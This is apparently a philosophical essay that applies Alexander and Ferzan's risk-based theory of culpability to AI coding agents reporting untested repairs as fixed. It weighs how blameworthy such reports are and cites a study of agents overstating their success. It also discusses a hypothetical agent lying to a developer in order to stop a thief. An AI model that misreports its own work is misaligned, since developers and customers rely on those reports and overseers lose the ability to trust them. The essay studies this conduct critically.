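# Risk-Based Theories of Culpability and False Reports by AI Agents

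## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Culpability is the amount of blame an act deserves, which can differ from the amount of harm it causes. A driver who aims at a pedestrian and misses has caused no harm but still deserves a lot of blame. Criminal law grades culpability mainly by state of mind. Causing a death on purpose is worse than causing one by knowingly taking a risk, which is worse than causing one by failing to notice the risk. Risk-based theories replace these grades with a single measure. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan defend one such theory in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse. On their view, blame depends only on the risks to other people's interests that an actor believes it is imposing and its reasons for imposing them. Someone who knowingly causes harm is then at the far end of the same scale as everyone who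 consciously takes an unjustified risk.

Alexander and Ferzan had human offenders in mind, but their view also bears on false reports by AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It usually finishes with a report, which may be the only part of the work that anyone reads. Sometimes the agent reports success without having checked. If the report is false, and the agent thought failure was likely when it made the report, is that as bad as lying? The measure of blame used here is Alexander and Ferzan's, but its application to agents' reports is not.

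### One report, three levels of confidence

A developer asks a coding agent to repair a payment routine that sometimes charges customers twice. The agent edits the code and replies, "The bug is fixed." It has not tested the repair, and the bug remains. The reply is an unverified report, which is an unqualified claim that work succeeded, made without the check that would have shown whether it did.

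Suppose three agents are 99%, 70% and 5% sure that the repair failed, and everything else is the same. All three write the same words and skip the same test, and the developer who trusts them ships the same broken code. The agent that is 99% sure is lying. The agent that is 5% sure had fair grounds to think its report was true, but was wrong. The agent that is 70% sure is the difficult case, because it thought the repair had probably failed and could have found out, but wrote "fixed" anyway.

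Real agents make very similar reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to repair a database that was missing its tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said that they would now exist in time. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent rechecked its routine only when challenged. The routine was discarding every chunk of database code because each chunk began with a comment. The agent had made a real edit, but its claim of success was false. A transcript like this doesn't show how likely the agent thought failure was. The three versions of the payment case differ only in that estimate, so the example has to stipulate it.

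A missing test does not by itself make a report bad. When Yang and colleagues annotated a sample of reports, they did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had not tested it. For instance, they accepted one agent's statement that an installation command had generated a certain file. The agent never checked for the file afterwards, but the file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally produces that file. The 0.05 agent may have about equally good grounds for its claim.

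### Four states of mind

The terms that American lawyers use for states of mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for legislatures to adopt. Its definitions apply separately to each element of an offence. An element can be a result of what someone does or a circumstance in which they do it, and false reports involve both. The bug is still there when the agent replies, so its presence is a circumstance. The developer's false belief and the double charges are results.

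Under the Code, a person acts purposely toward a result when it is their "conscious object" to cause it. They act knowingly toward a result when they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it, and knowingly toward a circumstance when they are aware that it exists. A reckless person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A negligent person takes the same sort of risk without noticing it, but should have noticed.

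The 0.99 agent knows that its report is false. It is also practically certain that a developer who trusts the report will form a false belief, though it may be much less sure that a customer will lose money, since the developer might run a test before shipping. The agent also acts purposely if it wants the developer to believe something false, but an agent that only wants to close the task may not care what the developer believes.

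The Code's categories are harder to apply to the 0.7 agent. It looks reckless about the developer's losses, but it might count as knowing that its own report is false. Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows an existing fact if they are aware of a "high probability" of it, unless they actually believe the opposite. The 0.7 agent does not believe the opposite, so the classification depends on whether 0.7 is high, and the Code gives no number. Simons (2014) writes in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* that knowledge often requires awareness of a very high probability, which would probably make the 0.7 agent reckless. The classification is close either way, and a theory that did not require it would have an advantage.

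The Code has no number for "substantial" either, so it doesn't settle whether the 0.05 agent's risk qualifies. A one-in-twenty chance of failure could be trivial for a spelling mistake in a log file and serious for a routine that moves money. Recklessness also depends on more than the size of the risk. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the scheme, quotes the drafters' example of a surgeon who performs an operation that is very likely to kill the patient, reasonably thinking that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless, despite the size of the risk. The payment agents have no comparable excuse, at least as their example stands, since all three could have run a test. None of them is negligent about this risk, because each has noticed it.

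The Code ranks the four states from purpose, the most culpable, to negligence, the least. Justice Elena Kagan explained why in *Borden v. United States* (2021, text on FindLaw), comparing a driver who steers at a hated neighbour with a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and ploughs ahead. The getaway driver would have preferred a clear road, but both drive straight at a person they know is there. Reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk, but they do not make "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm", a phrase of Kagan's quoted in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*. The ranking affected Charles Borden's sentence, because he faced a minimum of fifteen years in prison instead of a maximum of ten if his earlier conviction for reckless assault counted as a "violent felony". The Court held that it did not.

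Negligence is ranked last because the negligent person, as the Hawaii State Legislature puts it in its commentary, was inadvertent. The usual argument for ranking knowledge above recklessness is one of degree. Simons gives the example of a cyclist riding fast on a path shared with pedestrians. The cyclist is more to blame for keeping up speed when a collision seems very likely than when it seems merely possible.

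Simons reports an experiment in which Francis Shen and coauthors asked ordinary people to sort scenarios into the Code's categories and to assign punishments. The participants could tell purposeful from knowing conduct, and reckless from negligent, but they could not reliably tell knowing from reckless. Simons suggests that they may not see why a mere increase in the perceived risk should be decisive. The 0.99 agent and the 0.7 agent are separated by this same distinction. It could still be worth drawing, since people struggle to apply plenty of sound distinctions.

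Alexander and Ferzan's disagreement with the Code begins with the same part of it. The chapter *The Essence of Culpability* (2009) acknowledges that the Code is much clearer than the common law was, then reconstructs its scheme of culpability starting from recklessness.

### Credence, and what counts as a lie

The percentages in the payment example are credences. *Lying, risk and accuracy* (Krauss 2017) defines a credence as a degree of confidence in a statement, from 0 for the least possible to 1 for the most. The three agents have credences of 0.99, 0.7 and 0.05 in "the repair failed", so their credences in the sentence they write, "the bug is fixed", are 0.01, 0.3 and 0.95. Applying the term to an AI agent assumes that something inside the model, or in its behaviour, plays the part that confidence plays in people. The example makes this empirical assumption without arguing for it.

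Here, a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes a story by Sartre in which a prisoner, meaning to mislead his interrogators, tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner still lied. Likewise, if the 0.99 agent's repair had happened to work, its report "The bug is fixed" would still have been a lie.

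The traditional definition also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement, which philosophers dispute. The standard counterexample is a frightened witness who gives false testimony in open court without hoping that anybody will believe it. Most people would call that lying. Neri Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, sees growing agreement that lying does not require an intention to deceive. We don't need to settle the dispute for the payment case, because we can assume that the agent expects and wants the developer to take its word.

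The other difficulty is harder to step around. "Believes to be false" fits someone who is certain or nearly so, and fits the middle of the scale badly. Krauss imagines a speaker with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain who says flatly that it won't. She is not confident enough for anyone to say that she believes it will rain, so on the orthodox account she has not lied. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, which come apart over the 0.7 agent:

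| Test for a lie | 0.99 agent | 0.7 agent | 0.05 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the statement false | Lie | Unclear | No lie |
| Believes it at least probably false | Lie | Borderline | No lie |
| Is more confident that it is false than that it is true | Lie | Lie | No lie |
| Does not believe it true | Lie | Lie | No lie |

The "probably false" test comes from the philosopher Thomas Carson, and the 0.7 agent is borderline under it because "probably" has no exact value. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili sets the threshold at 0.75 for the sake of argument, then asks why 0.7 or 0.6 would not also be enough for a lie. He proposes the comparative test in the third row, which puts the boundary where the speaker starts to think the statement more likely false than true. The last test is the broadest because it also covers speakers who have no idea whether what they are saying is true. Seana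 Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people who are agnostic about a statement and assert it without qualification are lying. Marsili thinks such assertions are misleading but not lies.

His comparative test seems the best of the four, since any higher cut-off looks arbitrary. If he is right, the 0.7 agent has told a lie, and the question of whether its report is *as bad as* a lie becomes whether a lie told at 0.7 is as bad as one told at 0.99. The comparison is the same, because calling the report a lie doesn't change what either agent did or how much blame each deserves.

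### "The bug is fixed" and "I ran the tests"

Suppose the agent had also said, "I ran the tests." If it is aware that it ran none, this is a plain lie, and every test in the table gives the same verdict. The agent's credence is not at issue because it has no uncertainty about what it did, whereas it can honestly be unsure whether "The bug is fixed" is true of the code.

The two sorts of report also differ in frequency. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Only 13 misdescribed which actions the agent had taken, or when. In 235, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, as in "The bug is fixed", sometimes when its edits were real and its checks had passed. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

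A developer who reads "The bug is fixed" may well infer that the agent checked, and the agent may know this. If so, the report implies something the agent knows to be false, whatever its credence that the repair worked. Most philosophers would call this misleading rather than lying, because the agent never said that it had checked, although Marsili notes that some linguists count implied falsehoods as lies too. The agent could have avoided the implication by writing "I've changed the code but haven't tested it." This problem applies equally to all three agents, so it cannot explain any difference between them.

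### What "as bad as a lie" could mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and an argument that supports one of them can easily leave the others untouched.

It could mean *the same kind of wrong*. Krauss imagines a statute that defines theft as taking at least $100. Someone who took $40 would have done the same kind of thing on a smaller scale. He thinks flat assertions made at middling credence are related to lies in the same way. On this reading, the 0.7 agent and the 0.99 agent could commit the same kind of wrong even though one deserves less blame.

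It could instead mean *the same degree of blame*. Two wrongs can differ in kind and still deserve equal blame, as when a fraud and a burglary deserve equal sentences, but comparing them requires a scale. The risk-based view provides one. Alexander and Ferzan built it to settle how much punishment offenders deserve, and all of *Crime and Culpability* is about what criminal law would look like if no one were punished more than they deserved. We can use the scale to measure how bad a coding agent's conduct was without punishing the agent or deciding whether it could deserve punishment. On that scale, the 0.7 agent and the 0.99 agent in the payment case as described are not equally to blame, because their stakes and reasons are the same but one believes it is imposing a smaller risk.

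Or it could mean *the same degree of blame in some cases only*. The law already treats some reckless people this way. Simons describes a torturer who means to keep his victim alive, to prolong his own pleasure, and kills him by accident. The torturer did not aim at the death and was not practically certain of it, yet he seems at least as culpable as many deliberate killers, and American law can convict him of murder. A courier who carries a locked box for a known drug dealer, has the key and chooses not to look inside may count as knowing what the box contains. An agent is in a rather similar position if it suspects its repair has failed and does not run an easy test. If this reading is right, the 0.7 agent's report could be as bad as some lies without being as bad as the 0.99 agent's, and we would still need to find out which lies those are.

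## How knowledge and purpose are folded into recklessness

The *Model Penal Code* leaves unclear whether the agent that is 70% sure its repair failed knows that its report is false or is only reckless. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan think we can work out how much blame the agent deserves without settling this, because they take knowledge and recklessness to be different amounts of the same fault. Alexander argued for a unified conception of criminal culpability in *Insufficient concern* (2000). Joshua Dressler replied in the same volume of the *California Law Review* with "Does One Size Fit All?", and Alexander and Ferzan (2009) later built a theory of the whole criminal law around Alexander's unified conception.

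### From choices to two variables

Alexander and Ferzan's argument starts from the claim that people deserve blame only for what they control. Someone who fires a gun controls whether to pull the trigger, but not whether the target steps aside a moment later. People therefore deserve blame for their choices. *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* (Walen 2010), a critical discussion of their book, takes a line from it as the slogan for this view: "Choice is a desert basis. Causation is not." "Desert" means what a person deserves.

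A choice deserves blame, they argue, when it shows insufficient concern for other people's legally protected interests, such as life, bodily integrity and property. This concern is mostly not a matter of feelings. Simons's 2010 review, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, retells their example of Darla, who plays Russian roulette with Abe. She is very fond of him, and his death might devastate her, but pulling the trigger still shows insufficient concern for his life because she risked it for a game. By the same reasoning, the theory can apply to an AI agent's report even if the agent has no feelings about the developer. The agent does need something that works as an estimate of risk and something that works as a reason, and the payment example assumes that it has both.

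How much concern a choice shows depends on how likely the actor believes the harm to be and on the actor's reasons for risking it. These two factors are enough to describe the Code's top two categories, purpose and knowledge. A person who knows that a death will follow believes it is almost certain, so knowledge is the top of the scale of believed risk. Purpose concerns the actor's reasons, and wanting someone dead is ordinarily one of the worst reasons for putting their life at risk. But someone who shoots a murderous attacker may be aiming to kill and have an excellent reason.

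In Justice Kagan's example, a driver who steers at his neighbour and a getaway driver are both nearly certain to hit someone. The Code puts them in separate categories, while Alexander and Ferzan would say that they impose the same risk but that the first has a worse reason. Alexander and Ferzan could say the same of two versions of the 0.99 agent, one that aims to make the developer believe something false and one that aims only to close the task.

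If believed risk and reasons account for everything that makes knowing and purposeful conduct bad, then knowledge and purpose are not separate kinds of fault. Critics dispute this premise, especially over whether an intention to harm or deceive adds something further. But the reduction explains some cases that are difficult for the Code, such as the torturer who kills his victim by accident. His reason for running the risk was about as bad as a reason can be, which makes up for the lower probability of death. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* describes a related view, widespread among philosophers and criminal-law theorists, that culpability depends on how well a person's reasoning responds to reasons, rather than on which of the four states of mind they had.

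### Weighing risks against reasons

Alexander and Ferzan reduce the criminal law to one instruction. People should choose only those acts whose risks to others, as they themselves estimate them, are outweighed by the interests they are trying to advance. An act is culpable when

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … > q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

On the left, each p is the actor's credence that a certain harm will follow, and each h is how bad that harm would be. On the right, each r is the weight of a reason for acting, and each q is the actor's credence that the facts behind the reason hold. The left side follows the sum that Simons finds in their advice on sentencing. They also discount each benefit by the chance of achieving it, and the right side expresses that discount in the same notation.

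The credence that a report is false is only one factor in p. Suppose the 0.7 agent thinks there is an even chance that the developer will ship the code without testing it, whether or not the repair worked. Then it believes it is imposing a 35% risk of double charges (0.7 × 0.5). People often skip this step or get it wrong. Simons imagines a driver who runs a red light, thinking that she has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian and that a pedestrian she hits has a 20% chance of serious injury. The risk of serious injury is 2%, but she might add the figures and conclude that it is 30%. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that her blame depends on whatever figure she reaches, but Simons worries that she may not reach one. An agent could likewise have a fairly definite credence that its code is broken but no particular view about the risk to customers.

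The credences on both sides are the actor's own, however inaccurate. In one of the book's examples, a man drops a bowling ball from a rooftop to measure gravity, believing that there are people below. His companion thinks the danger is greater than he does, the doorman would put it slightly lower, and a window washer can see that hardly anyone is there. Alexander and Ferzan think it would be arbitrary to judge the man by any of these onlookers' estimates, so they use his. Simons answers that they have overlooked a better standard, the estimate of a reasonable person in the man's position. If Alexander and Ferzan are right, the 0.7 agent is equally to blame even if a more capable agent, looking at the same code, would have been 95% sure that the repair had worked.

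The reasons are also the actor's own, although they need not be its motives. Alexander and Ferzan's proposed jury instruction includes any other reason that might justify the conduct, provided that the actor is aware of it. An agent that says "fixed" mainly to finish its task might also know that the developer needs an answer before a meeting in five minutes. The meeting then counts in the agent's favour, but it wouldn't if the agent didn't know about it.

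A court, not the actor, decides whether the reasons outweigh the risks, and it applies an objective standard. Simons illustrates this by adapting one of the book's stories. A couple giving a dinner party for people who could help their careers have left their small child in the bath. They remember the child, put the chance of drowning at 1 in 1,000, and decide that an uninterrupted evening is worth the risk. Under the theory, their blame depends on their own estimate of the risk, even if it is far too low, but not on their opinion that the risk is worth taking. The same would be true of an agent whose training had led it to value closing tasks above leaving people with true beliefs. If it sincerely judged that finishing early justified a 70% chance of misleading the developer, that judgment would not reduce its blame.

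Alexander and Ferzan excuse mistakes about facts but not mistakes about values, and the difference is hard to justify. They think that nobody can choose, in the moment, to notice what they haven't noticed. Walen replies that a callous person also can't choose, in the moment, to stop believing that her concern for others is sufficient. Alexander and Ferzan admit in a footnote that they can only assert their belief in the asymmetry. This is a gap in the theory, but it has little effect on the payment case, because the three agents noticed the risk and so the excuse for mistakes of fact doesn't apply to them. If we excused mistaken values too, we would have to excuse any liar who sincerely thought that lying was fine.

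Alexander and Ferzan would punish only a gross deviation from what a reasonable or law-abiding person would do, since someone whose reasons almost justify the risk is only minimally culpable. When we are grading blame rather than punishing, we can drop the requirement of a gross deviation and say that an agent deserves a little blame for a report that narrowly fails the test.

### Small risks and good reasons

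Alexander and Ferzan argue in *The Essence of Culpability* that the Code's requirement that a risk be substantial is not independent of its requirement that the risk be unjustifiable. The surgeon in the drafters' example had a good enough reason to take a very large risk, and even a tiny risk can be unjustifiable if the reason for taking it is bad enough. A separate test of whether the risk was "substantial" therefore either repeats the comparison of the risk with the reasons for it or excuses someone who took an unjustifiable risk.

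They apply this to some very small risks. Frankie drives carefully to the house of a person she intends to murder. Even careful driving can kill someone on the way, and her reason for the trip has no social value, so they conclude that the drive itself is reckless. Deborah drives just as carefully and gets only the slightest enjoyment from it, which they consider a close case. Simons agrees that the threshold should be dropped, or at least that it should not protect people with especially bad reasons. But he thinks a small benefit is enough to justify a small risk. If Frankie had taken the car instead of her bicycle to drop a friend at a shop, her driving would probably be justified, whatever she planned to do on arrival. Consent can also justify a small risk. Other road users would hardly object to Deborah's careful driving, even though she barely enjoys it.

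Without the threshold, we no longer have to decide whether an agent that sees a 5% chance its repair failed is taking a substantial risk, which we could not settle using the Code. We ask instead what the agent gained by skipping the test. If the test would have taken ten seconds and the routine moves money, the agent gained almost nothing, and its report may deserve some blame despite being probably true. If the test would have taken the payment system offline for a day, a plain "fixed" is easier to justify, though adding "but I haven't tested it" would still have taken only a few words. If the developer said, "Don't test anything, just tell me when you think it's done," the developer accepted the risk, much as other drivers accept Deborah's.

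Reasons can also reverse the Code's ranking. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one knows that somebody will die. Darla, assuming her six-chamber revolver holds one bullet, believes Abe has a one-in-six chance of dying. Yet Darla deserves the blame, because she acts recklessly for a frivolous reason, while the person at the switch acts knowingly for a weighty one. Antill (2025) goes further in *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, arguing that a reluctant person who causes harm on purpose will often show more concern for the victim than a callous person who acts recklessly, or even negligently. Alexander and Ferzan's theory allows the comparison with recklessness, but they would have to disagree with him about negligence.

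The same reversal can happen with reports. Suppose a thief can read the developer's messages and is about to empty customers' accounts through the faulty routine, but will give up if he thinks the agent has repaired it. An agent that is 99% sure the bug remains writes "The bug is fixed." It expects the developer to believe this too, and to ship code that will charge a few customers twice before the agent can explain. The agent has lied, but it accepted a small loss to prevent a much larger one, so it deserves less blame than the 0.7 agent that wrote the same sentence to finish sooner.

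Alexander and Ferzan describe a drug courier who thinks there is a 1% chance that his suitcase contains drugs and doesn't look inside. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court might say that he knows it does, which they think is absurd. Simons finds their complaint surprising, since the doctrine lets the law take account of reasons, as they want it to. If the courier keeps the suitcase shut so that he can stay in the gang and collect the profits, Simons thinks this bad reason may make him about as culpable as a courier who is 90% sure there are drugs inside. The courier is less culpable if he does it out of friendship for someone he admires.

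But Simons's comparison depends on the second courier's motive. If both couriers act for money and one believes he is running ninety times the risk, the two-variable formula makes him far more culpable. An agent that skips an easy test because it would rather not know the result has a poor reason for sending an unverified report, and that makes sending it worse. The poor reason doesn't turn a 5% chance of failure into knowledge, or make the agent as culpable as one that had the same reason and was almost sure of failure.

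### What follows for a report that has been sent

Sandroni and Katz (2022), in *Redoing Criminal Law*, call Alexander and Ferzan's proposals both commonsensical and mind-bogglingly radical. The proposals are radical mostly in their consequences, and the one readers notice first is that results do not affect blame. A driver who speeds round a blind bend and just misses an oncoming car deserves the same punishment as if he had killed everyone in it. He would deserve it even if the road had been empty, so long as he believed he was taking the same risk.

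Alexander and Ferzan support this with cases in which results look like pure chance. In one, twenty people fire at a victim to join a gang. They know that only one rifle holds a live round, but not which one. It is hard to care which of them turns out to be the killer. Alexander and Ferzan also ask why a lucky good result doesn't make someone less blameworthy if a bad result can make them more so.

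An agent can deserve blame for a report that turns out true by luck. If the 0.7 agent's repair happens to work, the developer ships good code, but the agent still wrote "fixed" while thinking that the repair had probably failed. It deserves as much blame as if the customers had paid twice. The same goes for a false report that nobody opens, provided that the agent expected someone to rely on it. Anyone who judges agents only by the false reports that caused trouble will therefore miss some blameworthy conduct and treat some agents more harshly than others that did the same thing.

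Walen rejects this part of the theory. He points out that we live with luck everywhere else. If two people invest with equal care and one loses money, the loser has no claim on the other's profit. He argues that people who choose wrongly take the risk of having to answer for whatever harm follows. Punishing the harm shows the victim that she counts, and it gives the state a workable way to deter, because nobody could police every culpable risk. These are reasons to punish harmful acts more severely, but they give much less support to the idea that the unlucky person was worse, which a measure of blame has to settle. A developer who has lost money may have a stronger claim to an apology or a refund than one who hasn't, even if the agent made the same choice in both cases.

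The theory also implies that nobody is culpable for a risk they did not notice. Alexander and Ferzan say that no human could obey an instruction to notice and remember everything that bears on risks to others. Margareth Etienne, who reviewed the book in 2010, agrees, and thinks most of us could not live with the result. If a fourth payment agent wrote "The bug is fixed" without noticing any possibility of failure, it would not be culpable for the report under the theory, though that verdict is contentious and needs its own argument.

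However, noticing a risk does not require an explicit thought. Alexander and Ferzan also count what they call opaque recklessness. A driver who runs a red light with a vague sense that it is dangerous is reckless about the specific dangers she would have named after a moment's thought. By analogy, an agent could be reckless without writing "this probably failed" in its working notes, if it had some general recognition that the repair was shaky and would have explained it that way when asked. Simons doubts that there is always a fact about which danger a vague unease refers to, even though a driver's blame could depend on whether she dimly had a pedestrian or a parked car in mind.

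Finally, an act counts only once the risk is out of the actor's control, which lawyers call the "last act" requirement. On this view, a man who comes up behind his victim, points a loaded gun and then runs away when he hears a siren is not guilty of a crime if he believed the gun endangered no one until he fired it, because he could still have changed his mind. Walen thinks this is badly wrong. He describes a gunman who chases someone through a crowd, trying to get a clear shot, and loses him. Alexander and Ferzan can blame the gunman for frightening people but not for trying to kill, which in Walen's view makes him only as culpable as a practical joker carrying a toy gun.

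The requirement is easier to accept for reports. A false sentence in an unsent draft does not frighten or mislead anyone, and we would not ordinarily blame someone who wrote it and then deleted it. Sending the report is usually the last act, because the agent's run ends there and it cannot retract the report. But in one of Alexander and Ferzan's examples, a bomber lights a long fuse and becomes culpable only when it has burned too far for her to put it out. Similarly, an agent that stays in the conversation has not yet given up control of the risk if it is certain that it can test the repair and correct its report before the developer relies on it.

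It would have to be certain, though. Simons notes that someone who carries a loaded gun often recognises a small chance that it will go off, and is already culpable for that smaller risk. A developer might ship the code within a minute of reading "fixed." Alexander and Ferzan also hold, in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* (2018), that the duration of a culpable act affects how culpable it is. Other things equal, an agent that expects people to rely on its report for months would be more to blame than one that expects a test the same afternoon.

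### Whether the simplification is real

Simons agrees with Alexander and Ferzan that luck in results should not matter, and he calls the basic idea powerful and elegant, but he thinks the elegance disappears when someone tries to use it. Alexander and Ferzan do not want juries to weigh cases with complete freedom, so they suggest that the legislature fix weights for different interests and types of reason, and that judges use a sentencing matrix. Simons's first objection is that these devices will bring back something like the old crimes. A man who shoots at his victim, wanting him dead, would be guilty of something like attempted murder, and a man who fires into the air, believing there is a small risk of killing someone, would be guilty of something like reckless discharge of a firearm. Simons may well be right about how courts would work, but a single scale could still be the correct account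 of blame even if officials had to divide it into rough bands.

His deeper objection concerns the word "reasons". Unlike probability, which is a number, reasons differ in kind. Alexander and Ferzan themselves grade reasons as evil, antisocial, trivial, decent, or weighty enough to justify or excuse the act, and they concede that someone will have to spell these grades out. Simons thinks the finished list could be as elaborate as the Code. The difficulty appears when we grade the payment agents' reasons. Wanting the developer to lose money is evil, hiding a failure to keep the developer's trust looks antisocial, and sparing the developer a wait is decent. Simply wanting the task to be over might be trivial, or it might be antisocial when someone else's money is at stake, and we can't tell which from the formula.

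Simons also argues that knowingly causing death differs from risking it in kind, not only in degree. He uses an example from Leo Katz in which a driver is speeding to hospital with sick passengers. In one version, the driver knowingly kills one pedestrian to save five passengers. In another, he takes a 20% risk of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger. The ratio of expected deaths to lives saved is one to five in both versions, but most people would find the first much harder to justify. Alexander and Ferzan lend Simons some support by allowing that a tunnel project which may justify several unpredictable deaths might not justify killing Sam, a neighbour with a rare condition who is certain to die from the drilling.

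There may be a third variable. Alexander and Ferzan say that when risks and reasons are the same, a person who had longer to reflect shows less concern for others than one who decided quickly. Simons points out that "insufficient concern" has changed its meaning here. In Darla's case it was a label for taking a risk without good enough reasons, but now it is measured separately. An agent that reasoned for a thousand lines about whether to admit it hadn't tested the repair, and then wrote "fixed", would be worse than one that wrote it immediately with the same credence and the same reason. That seems plausible, but risks and reasons alone don't explain it.

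Alexander and Ferzan have kept their view despite difficulties of this sort. Simons took part in a workshop on the manuscript of *Reflections*, and in the finished book Alexander and Ferzan still maintain that there is only one crime, "albeit one with varying magnitudes of culpability". One chapter covers people who violate deontological constraints, which are moral limits on what we may do to someone even to bring about a better result overall. It ends by discussing whether we can still judge culpability when ethics is so hard. Their *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022) describes the book as taking on harder questions that their first book did not cover, not as rethinking their views. They seem to regard the messiness of reasons as a set of puzzles within the theory, not as a reason to bring back purpose and knowledge as separate faults.

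That position is defensible, because the reduction never needed reasons to be simple. The Code has the same complexity in the word "unjustifiable", which, as Simons himself says, it does little to explain. The theory makes this complexity explicit without adding to it. But the theory has to give up the suggestion that its formula explains most of culpability.

The hospital case is more damaging because it doesn't depend on reasons of different kinds. Alexander and Ferzan could answer that blame rises faster as the believed risk approaches certainty. Knowledge would still be at the top of the scale, but further from the middle than the probabilities alone suggest. That probably wouldn't satisfy Simons, but it is a smaller change than restoring a separate category. The change also matters less for the payment routine than for the pedestrian. We resist trading one certain death for five lives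 because of what we think is owed to the person who dies, and few people feel the same about a double charge that the company can refund. The change could matter a great deal for a report that a hospital's alarm is working.

The problem with reasons also arises only in some comparisons. The agents at 0.99 and 0.7 have the same reason for writing "fixed", so we can rank them without deciding how bad that reason is. But to use the formula to compare the 0.7 agent's report with a lie told for a different reason, such as the lie that stopped the thief, we have to judge the reasons themselves.

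## What a false report puts at risk

The payment agents differ in how likely they think it is that the repair failed. Alexander and Ferzan's formula multiplies the chance of a harm by how bad the harm is for somebody, but a failed repair is only a fact about code. To apply the formula to a report, we have to say what the report risks. There are three candidates: the statement might be false, the listener's beliefs might become less accurate, or the listener might lose something by acting on those beliefs.

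### Falsehood, inaccuracy and loss

Economists who study communication have reason to distinguish lying, deception and damage, because in their models each can occur without the others. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) describes an informed sender and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. The message is a lie if its accepted meaning conflicts with what the sender believes. It is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. It is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. A seller who exaggerates to buyers who expect exaggeration and discount it correctly is lying without deceiving anyone. A deceptive message does no damage if the receiver would have made the same decision anyway.

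If the developer never opens the agent's report, "The bug is fixed" is still false, but nothing else has gone wrong. If the developer reads the report, believes it, and still runs the usual tests before shipping, they hold a false belief for a few minutes and lose very little. The customers pay twice only if the developer relies on the report instead of running the tests.

The falsehood of a sentence does not harm anyone by itself, so it is a poor candidate for the harm at risk in a risk-based theory. Some philosophers have held that asserting a falsehood is wrong whatever its effects, but their theories are not about risking harm. In *Deception in Morality and Law*, Alexander and Sherwin (2003) survey explanations of why lying is wrong, beginning with harm to the listener's interests. Lies create false beliefs, and people act on false beliefs to their detriment. Alexander and Sherwin note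 that this explanation supports only a weak prohibition on lying, because it allows benevolent lies and lies in self-defence. That is hardly a problem for the risk-based view, which already holds that a good reason can justify a risk, as in the lie that stopped the thief.

Alexander and Sherwin also describe an argument, which they trace to Mill, that lies wear away the trust people need to deal with each other. A developer who discovers one false "fixed" may recheck the next ten reports, nine of which are true. This is a practical loss too, though it falls on more people and usually depends on someone discovering the false report.

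The risk in a false report can therefore be described as a risk of inaccurate belief or of practical loss. Practical loss is closer to the interests that Alexander and Ferzan had in mind. Treating accurate beliefs as a further interest extends their view, and the extension is useful because an agent may have a fairly good idea of what the developer will believe but almost no idea of what the developer will do next.

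### Krauss's account

Krauss explains why liars deserve blame in terms of risk, as Alexander and Ferzan explain culpability, though he does not draw on their work. People use their credences to decide how to get what they want, and they tend to fail when those credences are inaccurate. A liar expects that a listener who trusts her will end up with a less accurate credence, so she imposes a risk on the listener and deserves blame for it.

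Krauss calls the listener's actual loss of accuracy "epistemic damage", and the loss that the speaker expects "expected epistemic damage". Only the actual damage depends on whether the statement is false. A liar who tells the truth by mistake expected to do damage but did none. Krauss ties blame to the expected damage, so he agrees with Alexander and Ferzan about luck. The expected damage also depends on trust. A speaker who knows that the listener won't believe them expects to do no damage.

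Krauss argues that a more confident liar should expect to do more damage because each speaker measures the damage from her own credence. This holds even though the developer reads the same words from the 0.99 agent and the 0.7 agent, and becomes equally confident in the repair either way. Krauss assumes what epistemologists call immodesty, which means that a rational person expects her own credence to be more accurate than any other she could adopt, since otherwise she would switch. She therefore expects a listener who moves away from her credence to become less accurate, and the surer she is that her statement is false, the further away the listener ends up.

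Krauss's later dissertation, *Three Essays on Applied Epistemology* (2019), separates this harm from practical harm with a story about Albert, who knows that rain is forecast but tells Bob that it will stay dry. Bob goes out without an umbrella, gets soaked and catches pneumonia. Albert is at least partly responsible for the soaking, but he had already harmed Bob by giving him a false belief. Krauss admits that we could measure this harm in other ways, such as by lost knowledge, lost justification or damage to someone's ability to reason. He compares the choice to assessing a broken nose, where we might care about the bones or the sense of smell. He uses accuracy as his all-purpose measure, and it suits the payment case because a developer who had no idea whether the repair worked had no knowledge to lose. A measure based on lost knowledge would therefore put the damage from even the 0.99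 agent's lie at zero.

Krauss uses this account to argue against the orthodox view that a liar must believe her statement is false. He describes a speaker who says it won't rain, although her credence that it will is 0.6. On the orthodox view, she isn't lying. Yet like a liar, she expects anyone who trusts her to end up worse off, and the two cases differ only in the size of the risk. Krauss concludes that either the orthodox view is wrong or lying isn't a particularly interesting category.

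Krauss prefers to replace the belief requirement with a "worse-off requirement". Under this requirement, someone lies only if she expects that the listener's credence in her statement would become less accurate if the listener trusted her. He includes the condition about trust to stay neutral on whether a liar must intend to deceive, since a speaker can meet the requirement while knowing that nobody will trust her.

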